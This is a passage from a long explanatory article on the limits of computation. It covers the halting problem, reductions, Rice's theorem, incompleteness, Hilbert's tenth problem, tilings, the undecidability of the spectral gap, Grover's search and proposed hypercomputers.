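| Bits of memory | Greatest possible number of configurations | Time to run through them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

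Three hundred bits are fewer than 38 bytes, enough for only 37 characters of plain English text. For a laptop with 16 billion bytes of memory, the number of configurations has about 39 billion digits.

Cleverer methods settle many programs without this waiting. For example, anyone can see that "while true, do nothing" never halts. No one knows whether some method could quickly settle all programs with n bits of memory, though most computer scientists expect that none can. The checker also can't fit on the kind of device it checks with room left for q's few extra instructions. If it could, q would run on the same device and the checker would be wrong about it. The finite version of the problem is therefore solvable, but solving it takes a larger machine than those being checked and, with any known general method, an impractical amount of time.

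### Intractable problems, where speed buys a little

Intractable problems do have correct methods, so extra speed always helps with them. If a task of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, each increase of one in n doubles the work. A thousandfold speed-up then raises the largest manageable n by about 10, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the task takes n² steps instead, the same speed-up multiplies the largest manageable n by about 32.

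The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна gives the example of a courier who wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. It says a computer would take 77 years to try every order of 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30, which implies a speed of about a billion routes a second. The problem can be solved much faster than by trying every route. A method known since 1962 builds the best route from the best partial routes in about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 30 cities takes about 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. Its running time still grows exponentially, and nobody has found a method that always avoids exponential growth or proved that none exists.

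For some other problems, the slowness is a theorem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Take two limits on running time, f(n) and g(n), for inputs n symbols long, and suppose that g(n) grows faster than f(n) multiplied by its own logarithm. The theorem states that some decision problem has a method that takes at most about g(n) steps, but no method that takes at most f(n). (A machine must be able to calculate g(n) within g(n) steps, which is true of n², 2ⁿ and the other limits in common use.)

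The proof adds a time limit to the diagonal argument. Let d be a program that takes the text of a program p, n symbols long, and runs p on that text until d has used g(n) steps of its own. If p answers "yes" in that time, d answers "no". Otherwise, d answers "yes". Now suppose some program e gives the same answers as d but needs only f(n) steps. When d receives the text of e, it has time to run e to the end, because g(n) leaves room for the overhead of simulation. It then gives the opposite answer to e, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. If e is too short for g(n) to cover the overhead, we can add useless instructions to e until it is long enough.

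If f(n) is 2 to the power n/2 and g(n) is 2ⁿ, the theorem yields a decidable problem for which every correct method takes exponentially long on some inputs. A natural example is deciding whether P stops on x within t steps, where t is written in decimal. Running P for t steps always gives the answer, but each extra digit in t multiplies the number of steps by about ten, and no method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Without the step limit, this becomes the halting problem, which no method can solve in any amount of time.

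### What Grover's search gains

Quantum computers offer a larger gain on some intractable problems than a thousandfold speed-up does. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, considered a search for one marked item among N unsorted items. An ordinary computer has to examine N/2 items for an even chance of finding it, while Grover's method takes about √N steps. For a million items, the ordinary computer has to examine 500,000, and Grover's method takes fewer than 1,500 steps.

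The method starts with the same amplitude, 1/√N, on every item. Each round first reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude, which puts it well below the average. The round then reflects every amplitude about the average, moving each to the same distance on the other side. This lifts the marked amplitude well above the average and hardly changes the others. Each round adds roughly 2/√N to the marked amplitude at first, and after about √N rounds, a readout is likely to give the marked item. Further rounds shrink the amplitude again, so the number of rounds has to be right.

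Grover's method can search the 2ⁿ settings of n switches in about 2^(n/2) steps, which roughly doubles the largest n that a computer can handle in a given number of steps. According to РБК-Україна, a quantum search on the courier problem would take two seconds for 20 cities and six months for 30, if each quantum step is as fast as an ordinary one. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so adding a few more cities makes the task impractical again.

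No better quantum method exists for a search of this kind, where the only way to learn about an item is to examine it. Bennett and colleagues proved that every quantum method needs a number of steps proportional to √N. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) gives a simpler proof of a sharper result, that even a ten per cent improvement is impossible. Bennett and colleagues note that a quantum computer might still do much better on problems with structure to exploit. Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring whole numbers exploits such structure and is exponentially faster than any known ordinary method.

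Grover's quantum search method reduces the number of steps in a search to roughly its square root, but this does not determine whether a search with no upper bound will ever halt. The method could check the first 10¹⁸ even numbers for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture in about a billion rounds. If it found none, the larger even numbers would still be unchecked.

The last table compares what a budget of 10¹⁸ steps can achieve with what a thousandfold speed-up would add.

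| Kind of problem | Reach with 10¹⁸ steps | Reach with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: a task that takes n² steps | n up to 1 billion | n up to about 32 billion |
| Intractable: a task that takes 2ⁿ steps | n up to 59 | n up to 69 |
| Intractable, with Grover's search through 2ⁿ possibilities | n up to about 119 | n up to about 139 |
| Undecidable: the halting problem, by running and waiting | confirms programs that stop within 10¹⁸ steps | confirms programs that stop within 10²¹ steps, but still no program that runs for ever |

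## Proofs that carry the limit to other questions

Once mathematicians have proved one problem undecidable, they can use it to prove others undecidable without repeating the diagonal argument. They do this with a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that solving the second would solve the first. If the halting problem can be translated into a new problem this way, no program can solve the new problem either.

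### Does this program ever print 7?

Suppose somebody offers us a program `prints7` that takes the text of any program and always reports correctly whether that program ever prints a 7. To turn it into a halting checker, we take any program P and input x and write a new program around them:

```
program t:
    run P on x, with all printing switched off
    print 7
```

P might print a 7 of its own along the way, so t switches off its printing. If P halts on x, t reaches the last line and prints a 7. If P runs for ever, t never gets there and prints nothing. So t prints a 7 exactly when P halts on x, and the checker is short:

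```
program halts(P, x):
    write out the text of t, with P and x filled in
    return prints7(t)
```

The checker writes out t's text, which is quick even if P would run for ever, and passes it to `prints7` without running t. Since `halts` cannot exist, `prints7` cannot exist either.

The direction of the translation matters. We can also translate the printing question into a halting question, by altering a program to stop as soon as it prints a 7 and to loop for ever where it would otherwise have stopped. This shows only that the printing problem is no harder than the halting problem. Easy problems translate into halting questions too. For example, we can write a program that stops if 91 is prime and loops if it isn't, so that asking whether 91 is prime becomes asking whether the program halts.

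### Rice's theorem

The argument did not depend on the number 7. In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that covers a large class of questions about programs.

Two programs are equivalent if they halt on exactly the same inputs and return the same output for each. A property of programs is semantic if equivalent programs either both have it or both lack it, as with the property of returning the square of every number. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

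The proof is a reduction like the last one. Let `loop` be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that it lacks the property. Some other program, b, has it. For any P and x, we write:

```
program t(n):
    run P on x and ignore the result
    run b on n and return its result
```

If P halts on x, then t is equivalent to b and has the property. If P runs forever on x, then t never halts on any input, so it is equivalent to `loop` and lacks the property. A program that could decide whether t has the property would therefore decide whether P halts on x, which no program can do for every P and x. If `loop` has the property, we choose a b that lacks it, and the same construction works with the answers reversed.

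For the squaring property, b can be the one-line program that returns n × n. Then t is a correct squaring program exactly when P halts on x. So no program could correctly mark every possible answer to the exercise "write a program that squares a number".

### What Rice's theorem leaves out

The table gives examples on both sides of the theorem's boundary.

| Question about a program | Does Rice's theorem cover it? | Is it decidable? |
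|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on input 0? | yes | no |
| Does it return n² for every n? | yes | no |
| Does its text contain the word "while"? | no, this concerns the text | yes, by reading it |
| Does it halt on input 0 within a million steps? | no, this concerns running time | yes, by running it |
| Does it answer every halting question correctly? | no, no program has this property | yes, the answer is always "no" |
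| Does it ever print a 7? | no, equivalent programs can differ | no |

The property in the last row is not semantic, so its undecidability needed a separate proof. A program that prints a 7 and then loops for ever is equivalent to one that loops without printing anything, since neither returns an output, but only one of them has the property.

Some questions about running time are also undecidable, although Rice's theorem doesn't cover them. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a second program that takes an input n symbols long and runs P on x for n steps. If P hasn't halted by then, the second program stops. Otherwise, it counts to 2ⁿ before stopping. Its running time stays below some fixed power of n exactly when P never halts on x. So no program can decide, for every program, whether its running time has such a bound.

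Rice's theorem concerns deciders that must handle arbitrary programs. It doesn't prevent a programmer from proving that one particular program is correct. For example, a one-line proof shows that "return n × n" computes the square of n. Engineers can also write programs in a restricted language that makes a property easy to check, or attach a proof to each program and reject any program that lacks one. The argument that no superintelligence can be certified safe applies Rice's theorem to AI systems, so it has the same limits.

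### Incompleteness from the halting problem

The halting problem also limits what mathematicians can prove from any fixed set of axioms. Take a system of axioms and rules of deduction that can express statements such as "P never halts on x". The system is checkable if a program can tell whether any given text is a valid proof, and sound if everything it proves is true. Now suppose that a sound, checkable system proved every true statement of the form "P never halts on x". Then this program would decide halting:

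```
program halts(P, x):
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
        run P on x for k steps, and return true if it has stopped
        return false if the k-th text proves "P never halts on x"
```

The texts are ordered by length and then alphabetically, so every possible proof appears in the list. If P halts, the third line eventually detects it. If P doesn't halt, a proof of that exists by assumption, and the fourth line eventually reaches it. Because the system is sound, the program never finds a proof of a false statement. The program would therefore decide halting, which no program can do, so every sound, checkable system leaves some true statement of this form unproved. The system can't disprove the statement either, because it proves nothing false.

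Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, makes this argument for any undecidable problem whose questions a program can translate into statements in the system's language. He adds that the system must leave infinitely many of these statements unsettled, because if there were only finitely many, a program could store their answers and decide the problem.

We can also construct a specific example. Let g be a program that takes the text of a program p, searches through all possible proofs, and stops if it finds a proof of "p never halts on its own text". Now run g on its own text. If g found a proof that it never halts, it would stop, and the system would have proved a false statement. A sound system can't do this, so g never finds a proof and runs forever. The statement "g never halts on its own text" is therefore true, but the system cannot prove it.

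We have just proved that g never halts, but only by assuming that the system is sound. The system can also prove that if it is sound, g never halts, but it cannot prove that it is sound. Some philosophers see our proof as evidence that human minds can do something no machine can.

Gödel published his incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper, so his proof did not rely on halting. To show that the system cannot prove that g never halts, we can also replace soundness with a weaker assumption, consistency, which means that the system never proves both a statement and its opposite. If the system proved that g never halts, g would halt. A system that can follow a finite computation step by step would then also prove that g halts, and so would be inconsistent.

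### Adding more axioms

Adding "g never halts on its own text" as an axiom gives a system that is still sound and checkable, and that settles a case the old one could not. But searching through the new system's proofs gives another program, g₁, and the new system cannot prove that g₁ runs for ever. The same argument applies to any system whose axioms are true and recognisable by a program. If ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics) is sound, it is one such system, so it also fails to determine S(n) once n is large enough. We could make every true statement of the form "P never halts on x" an axiom, but then no program could recognise the axioms, and nobody could reliably check a proof.

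Turing's 1938 thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, was an early study of repeatedly adding axioms to a system. One version starts with a system L₀. L₁ adds the axiom that L₀ is consistent, L₂ adds the axiom that L₁ is consistent, and so on. The system Lω comes after all the finite stages and combines their axioms, and Lω₊₁ adds the axiom that Lω is consistent. The labels on these stages are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Turing called such families of systems ordinal logics.

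Turing proved that every true statement of the form "P never halts on x" has a proof at some version of stage ω + 1. The stage has many versions because writing down the axioms of Lω requires a program that lists the earlier stages, and many programs can do this. For each P, Turing's method uses a listing program that works normally as long as P keeps running on x but would go wrong if P ever stopped. Knowing that the listing is legitimate therefore requires already knowing that P never halts on x. No program can pick out all the legitimate listings, and Turing thought that recognising them required intuition. The extra axioms do prove new theorems, but they don't provide a way round incompleteness, because the difficulty of deciding halting reappears in choosing which axioms to add.

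### Hilbert's tenth problem

A reduction can also lead to a question that involves neither programs nor proofs. In 1900, as the tenth of his 23 problems, Hilbert asked for a process to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² − 3y² = 1 has the solution x = 7, y = 4. The equation x² − 3y² = 2 has none, because no square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Trying every combination of values in turn will find a solution if one exists, so the problem is semi-decidable.

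Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions, is undecidable. Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. Their strategy was to encode the run of a program in an equation. A run that halts can be written as a finite table, where each row records the tape, the state and the scanned square at one step. The digits of a few very large numbers can encode the whole table, and equations can express the condition that each row follows from the one before.

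Extracting those digits requires powers such as 2ⁿ, where n is an unknown, but the exponents in a polynomial are fixed. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) recounts that Davis, Putnam and Robinson had a proof by 1960 for equations that allow unknown exponents. They still needed a way to express 2ⁿ with ordinary polynomials, and many mathematicians doubted that one existed.

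Matiyasevich used divisibility facts about the Fibonacci numbers to express exponential growth in polynomial equations. Later versions of the proof use equations like x² − 3y² = 1, whose positive solutions have y = 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2,911, 10,864, .... Each value is nearly four times the one before, so the values grow exponentially, although the equation contains nothing higher than a square. If the square of one value divides another value, the first value must divide the second's position in the list. For example, the first value that 4² divides is 10,864, which is eighth in the list, and 4 divides 8. Divisibility can be written as a polynomial equation, because "a divides b" means that a × c = b for some whole number c.

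The result is a single polynomial equation with a fixed number of unknowns and one adjustable coefficient n, which has a solution exactly when the program and input numbered n halt. A process that solved Hilbert's problem would therefore decide halting. Poonen points out that incompleteness carries over too. If ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom, proves only true statements about whole numbers, then there is a particular equation for which ZFC can prove neither that a solution exists nor that none does. The equation has no solution, because substituting one and doing the arithmetic would prove that a solution exists.

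Changing which numbers count as solutions changes the problem. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no solution in whole numbers, but it has one in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + b√−1 with a and b whole. To transfer undecidability to a larger number system, mathematicians look for extra equations that force the unknowns to be whole numbers. Adding these equations turns any question about whole-number solutions into a question about solutions in the larger system.

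Koymans and Pagano (2024) proved in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* that the problem is undecidable for every infinite number system whose elements can all be built from a finite set of them by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Equations like x² − 3y² = 1 no longer work for many of these systems, so the proof replaces them with elliptic curves, which have the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin had reached the same conclusion in 2010 by assuming an unproved conjecture. Koymans and Pagano avoided the conjecture by using a theorem about patterns in prime numbers to find suitable curves. About two months later, Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman released an independent proof.

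The fractions are not a system of this kind, because finitely many of them can't generate all possible denominators. Nobody knows whether a program can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Koymans and Pagano report that mathematicians generally expect that no program can, but they see no clear strategy for a proof.

### Tiling the plane

In the early 1960s, the logician Hao Wang asked whether a given finite set of square tile types, with a colour on each side, can cover the whole plane so that touching sides always match. Each type is in unlimited supply, and the tiles may not be rotated. If a set cannot cover the plane, there is some finite square it cannot fill, and a program can find one by trying larger and larger squares. Wang conjectured that any set that can cover the plane can also do so in a repeating pattern. Greenfeld (2025) explains in *Translational tilings* that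 this would have made the problem decidable, because a program could search for a repeating pattern and a square that cannot be filled at the same time.

In 1966 Wang's student Robert Berger proved the problem undecidable by encoding halting in the tiles. Each row of tiles represents a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and the row above represents the tape one step later. For example, the rule for state A in Turing's 0, 1, 0, 1 machine (print 0, move right, go to state B) becomes a tile with three special colours:

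- the bottom has the colour for "blank, scanned in state A"
- the top has the colour for "0"
- the right side has the colour for "state B arriving"

The next tile to the right must have "state B arriving" on its left side. It has "blank" on the bottom and "blank, scanned in state B" on top, so the row above starts with the machine scanning that blank in state B. No tile has the halting state on its bottom side, so if the machine halts, the next row is impossible to complete.

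The tiles simulate the machine only if its starting position appears somewhere. Otherwise, we could cover the plane with tiles for blank tape and never start the machine. According to *Strongly aperiodic SFTs on hyperbolic groups* (2022), Wang solved a version of the problem in which one special tile must appear. Berger removed that condition by using tiles that force a pattern of larger and larger squares, in which new runs of the machine keep starting. If the machine halts, any run with enough room reaches the halting state and blocks the tiling. If it never halts, every run can fill its space. The tiles therefore cover the plane exactly when the machine never halts.

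Berger's theorem also refutes Wang's conjecture, so some sets of tiles can cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern. Poonen gives an example with only 13 tiles.

Further reductions can start from the tiling problem instead of the halting problem. For example, *Medvedev logic is undecidable* (2026) presents the tiling problem as a tool for studying a system of logic.

### The spectral gap

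A result in quantum physics uses Robinson's 1971 simplification of Berger's tiles. A finite collection of quantum particles can have only certain total energies. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest, and it largely determines how a material behaves at low temperatures. Physicists want to know what happens to the gap as the number of particles grows without limit. They call a model gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap stays above some fixed positive amount, and gapless if the energies above the lowest merge into a continuous range.

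In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no program can decide for every model whether it is gapped or gapless, even if each model is certain to be one or the other. The particles in these models sit on a square grid, and each interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. A few finite matrices completely describe the interactions. For each number n, the proof constructs a model that is gapped if a universal machine halts on input n and gapless if it doesn't.

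The construction has to turn a process in time into a property of an unchanging state. It uses the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of choosing interactions whose lowest-energy state is a superposition of all the steps of a computation, each labelled with its time. The digits of an angle in one of the matrices encode the input n, and a quantum algorithm reads them at the start of the computation. A further interaction adds energy if the machine reaches its halting state.

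For a single run, this extra energy approaches zero as the system grows. Cubitt and colleagues therefore added a layer of Robinson's tiles, which force squares to form at every size that is a power of 4, and placed a copy of the machine along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, it halts in every large enough square. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total extra energy grows without limit.

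The full model also includes a separate state with energy zero. If the machine halts, the extra energy lifts every other state above this one, leaving a gap of at least 1. If the machine never halts, the lowest energies come from a known gapless system built into the model, so the model is gapless too.

This affects computer simulations, which examine finite grids and extrapolate. Some of these models look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a gap of 1 appears. No program can calculate the threshold for every model, just as no program can calculate a safe waiting time for every Turing machine.

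Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether their result also applied to a single line of particles, which is usually much easier to analyse. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) proves that it does, using a model that, unlike the earlier one, is gapless if the machine halts. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024), in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, found that the problem remains undecidable for some models on a square grid that look the same after a quarter turn, a symmetry the earlier models lacked.

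### Are the cases people meet in practice hard?

A reduction shows that a family of problems contains translations of halting questions. It doesn't show how common these are, or whether a mathematician or physicist working on something else would ever meet a hard one. Koymans and Pagano note that number theorists widely believe the problem for equations is decidable when there are only two unknowns, a case that includes many of the equations number theorists study.

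Aubrun, Blanc and Bournez (2024) proved in *The domino problem is decidable for robust tilesets* that a single algorithm can decide whether any robust set of tiles covers the plane. They call a set robust if it cannot cover the plane, or if it provably can because it satisfies a certain kind of repeating rule. The general theorem is not very surprising, because this definition requires a proof whenever a tiling exists, and a program can search for that proof. It is more surprising that the definition includes several famous sets, such as Robinson's, which mathematicians had built to be difficult by ruling out repeating patterns.

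Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Their theorem implies that the standard axioms don't settle whether some individual models are gapped, but their method can't identify which ones. It also can't show that the axioms leave any well-known open question unsettled, such as the physicist Duncan Haldane's 1983 conjecture that certain magnetic chains are gapped, which has strong numerical support but no proof.

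The construction for a line of particles is also very fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, proved that an arbitrarily small change to the interactions makes the gap decidable for that family of models. The original construction uses marker particles to divide the line into segments, each with room to run the machine. The markers raise and lower the energy by amounts that almost cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. If each marker adds even slightly more energy, the increase outweighs the remainder in all segments beyond a certain length, so a machine that needs a longer segment to halt no longer affects the gap. A program can then decide whether there is a gap by calculating this length and checking the finitely many shorter lines. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia say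 it is unclear whether the result for square grids is similarly fragile, but they don't expect such a simple change to disrupt the rigid pattern of Robinson's tiles.

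## Physical theory: could any machine go beyond a Turing machine?

The proofs so far show that no Turing machine solves the halting problem, but not that every physical object behaves like a Turing machine. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical device can compute what a Turing machine cannot. A hypothetical machine that could do this is called a hypercomputer.

### A claim about physics

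Turing's theorem can't prove the thesis that no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine, because it contains no statement about matter, space or time. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that "computations are physical processes", so what machines can compute depends on the laws of physics. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, treat the thesis as a family of claims, one for each physical theory, some of which may be true and others false. An idealised computer made of colliding billiard balls computes exactly what a Turing machine does, while Einstein's general relativity, taken alone, seems to allow more. One working hypercomputer would refute the thesis for the real world, but repeated failures to build one wouldn't prove it.

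Unpredictable behaviour isn't enough to show that a machine can go beyond a Turing machine. Ord (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, imagines watching a series of unstable particles for one half-life each and recording which ones decay. If the results are completely random, as quantum mechanics predicts, an endless record would almost certainly be one that no Turing machine could print. But nobody could use it to answer a mathematical question. A useful hypercomputer must give the right answers to a specified problem, and its users need a reason to trust them. Ord argues that this reason would have to come from a well-supported physical theory, as it does for ordinary computers.

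A question about matter can be undecidable without the matter being a hypercomputer. The spectral gap problem is undecidable for grids of particles that grow without limit, but every laboratory sample is finite. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues that nature would exceed a Turing machine only if a physical system had to resolve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

### The accelerating machine

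An accelerating machine, or Zeno machine, takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on. After n steps it has used 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. To decide whether a program P halts on input x, it writes 0 on a reserved square and then runs P on x. It changes the 0 to 1 only if P halts, so after one second the square shows the answer.

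Apart from its timing, this is an ordinary Turing machine, and Turing's definition doesn't specify how long a step takes. But if the squares are a centimetre wide, the head would have to move faster than light by the 35th step. The mathematician Brian Davies proposed a machine whose parts shrink as they speed up, so they have less far to travel. Ord replies that this requires unlimited precision. If each square is half as wide as the one before, the squares become smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, after about 110 steps. He says quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring a distance more finely than that.

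### How much a kilogram can compute

The machine would also run out of energy. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest level takes at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to one kilogram of matter, which has a total energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc². Even if all that energy went into computing, the kilogram could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A one-kilogram accelerating machine would exceed this rate at its 169th step, and each further step would need twice as much energy as the one before.

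Memory has a limit too. Under Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound, a system with diameter D and energy E has at most e^(πDE/ħc) distinguishable states, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same mass and volume was much lower, about 10³¹ bits, because he assumed the energy took the form of hot radiation.

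If these bounds are right, a sealed device of fixed size and energy can't be a hypercomputer. It can store only finitely many different questions, and an ordinary program with a table of the right answers could answer them just as well. A hypercomputer, like a true Turing machine, would therefore need an unlimited supply of space or energy.

### The lamp and the self-referring program

Some critics think the accelerating machine is logically impossible, whatever the physics. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in a finite period, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. He thought either answer led to a contradiction. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description specifies the lamp's state at every moment before the end, but not at the end.

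Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, uses Benacerraf's reply to argue against the accelerating machine. The machine has no last step, so its rules don't determine what is on the reserved square after one second. Its defenders must also assume that a mark stays as it is unless the machine changes it. Müller objects that a machine with this property could also be used to get absurd results, such as whether the last digit of π is odd or even, although π has no last digit.

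Ord's design avoids this difficulty by allowing the reserved square to change at most once, so the square eventually settles, unlike a dial that shows whether the latest digit of π is odd or even. The design still makes a substantial assumption about physics, that marks persist, but this assumption doesn't produce a contradiction here.

The physicist Karl Svozil raised a different worry in 1998. An accelerating machine can apparently decide whether accelerating machines halt, so a version of q, the program that does the opposite of what a halting checker predicts, ought to make the machine's answer wrong.

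Ord answers that nobody can build this q. If the machine p that q is examining runs for ever, q has to detect this and then stop. But an accelerating machine can detect it only by simulating all of p's infinitely many steps. That takes one second, after which q has no steps left in which to act on the result. A person can still see the unmarked square and act on it, but the machine can't.

In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* (2003), Ord and Kieu point out that accelerating machines can't generally use one another's results as input. An accelerating machine can mark its square if and only if a program P halts, but none can mark its square if and only if P runs for ever, because it would have to reverse an answer that comes only after all the steps.

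We could get around this by connecting an accelerating machine to an ordinary computer that reads the square and continues the computation. The combination would work like a Turing machine with a halting oracle, which can't solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. The diagonal argument therefore limits what hypercomputers could do but doesn't show that they are impossible.

### A computer outside a black hole

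General relativity might allow an endless computation to fit into a finite wait without a faster computer. Two clocks that take different paths between the same two events can record different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference can be infinite. A computer on one path could run for ever by its own clock, and signals from every point on that path could reach a single place and time where a traveller on another path arrives after a finite wait.

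The computer takes the endless path and runs P on x, sending a signal if P halts, while the user takes the other path. If a signal has arrived by the end of the user's journey, P halts; otherwise, P runs for ever.

Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), worked this out for a slowly rotating black hole, which has an outer and an inner horizon. The computer stays in a stable circular orbit outside. The user falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one in a finite time, and by then any signal the computer ever sends will have arrived. A black hole with no rotation or electric charge wouldn't work, because the user would hit the singularity before the later signals caught up. In a rotating black hole the singularity is a ring, which the user can miss.

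The journey looks dangerous because incoming radiation gains energy without limit near the inner horizon. If the computer transmitted forever, the user would receive infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that it only has to send one short message. Small disturbances also grow near the inner horizon until the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite there. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Amos Ori suggesting that the user could survive this too. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, with a disturbance a million years old, an object crossing the horizon would be distorted by less than one part in 10⁵⁵.

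Receiving the message is harder. Conditions before the journey don't fully determine what reaches the user at the inner horizon, so a false signal could appear. To guard against this, Etesi and Németi give the user and the computer a shared code beforehand, and the user carries a copy of P. From the signal's arrival time, the user can calculate roughly when the computer sent it, then run P far enough to check. However, the later the computer sends a signal, the shorter the burst that arrives, so the user's clock needs unlimited precision. Etesi and Németi accept that this may be impossible if no time shorter than the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, has any meaning. They accept that quantum theory may also make the plan fail because black holes slowly evaporate, which would eventually leave the computer with nothing to orbit.

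Borsten and Kim develop these quantum objections. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature could stop it from evaporating, but the computer would have to survive in that radiation for ever. At any temperature above absolute zero, a few particles have very high energies, and over an infinite time the computer would almost certainly meet one energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the ratio of the energy it can withstand to the temperature, but is always finite. The same problem arises in anti-de Sitter space, another Malament–Hogarth spacetime, where the computer moves outward for ever and experiences a constant temperature.

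They also argue that the inner horizon would burn up anyone who tried to cross it. That argument is less secure because it relies on a proposed principle of quantum gravity, which has no accepted theory yet. Their argument that no kind of charge could keep a black hole from evaporating has the same weakness.

In flat spacetime, a user can make more time pass for a computer than for themselves by accelerating away and coming back, as in the twin paradox, where the travelling twin ages less. Quantum theory predicts that an accelerating traveller experiences empty space as warm (the Unruh effect). From this, Borsten and Kim derive a limit on α, the computer's elapsed time divided by the user's. If the user can survive temperatures up to T for a time τ, then ln α is at most πkTτ/ħ, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one second allows a factor with about 53 trillion digits.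 No rocket could come near the required acceleration. Even if one could, the factor would be finite, so the user would have a very fast computer that still could not decide halting.

### Infinitely precise quantities

Other proposals involve storing the answers in a physical quantity. Suppose all pairs of a program and an input are listed, and let w be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts on its input and 0 if it doesn't. A device that held w exactly could answer any halting question by reading out enough digits. To get the first digit, it doubles w. If the result is at least 1, the digit is 1 and the device subtracts 1. Otherwise, the digit is 0. The device then doubles what remains to get the next digit, and so on.

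In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved that neural networks can exceed Turing machines if their weights are real numbers with unlimited digits. Such a weight can hold an infinite sequence of digits that no Turing machine can compute, and the network's arithmetic can extract them. Networks whose weights are fixed fractions cannot exceed Turing machines.

Noise is the obvious obstacle. Doubling w also doubles any error in it, so an error of one part in a billion affects the output after about 30 digits. If w is stored as the length of a one-metre rod, measuring the rod to the nearest Planck length gives only about 116 binary digits. Broersma and colleagues add that physicists use real numbers for convenience, which doesn't show that physical quantities have infinitely many digits. For example, the equations for a flowing liquid treat it as continuous, although it consists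 of molecules.

A defender could avoid measuring anything precisely by using a coin whose chance of landing heads is exactly w. The proportion of heads in a long run of tosses gives an estimate of w, but each extra binary digit requires about four times as many tosses, so 50 digits need about 10³⁰. Broersma and colleagues report that a range of idealised measurements also take exponential time, and they report a conjecture that this is true in every reasonable physical theory. Slowness alone doesn't rule out a counterexample to the physical thesis, because computability places no limit on time. But somebody would have to make a coin with that bias, and the bias would have to stay the same to 50 digits throughout the tosses.

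Ord suggests looking for a natural process that produces a number larger than S(n) for every n. The exact value isn't needed, since any overestimate gives a safe waiting time. Nobody knows of such a process.

### Kieu's quantum search

In 2001 the physicist Tien Kieu proposed using a quantum system to solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which would also solve the halting problem. The number of photons (particles of light) in each part of the apparatus represents the value of one unknown in a polynomial equation. The interactions are designed so that the energy of each arrangement is the square of the polynomial's value for those numbers. For x − 3 = 0, the energies for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 photons are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1. The lowest is 0, at the solution x = 3. For x + 1 = 0, the energies are 1, 4, 9 and so on. The lowest is 1, so no number of photons solves the equation.

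The system begins in the lowest-energy state of a simpler set of interactions, which physicists know how to prepare. The experimenter then gradually changes these interactions into the ones that represent the equation. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, if the change is slow enough, the system is very likely to stay in the lowest-energy state. The experimenter then counts the photons and substitutes the numbers into the equation. If they satisfy it, a solution exists. If they don't, no solution exists, provided the system is in its lowest-energy state.

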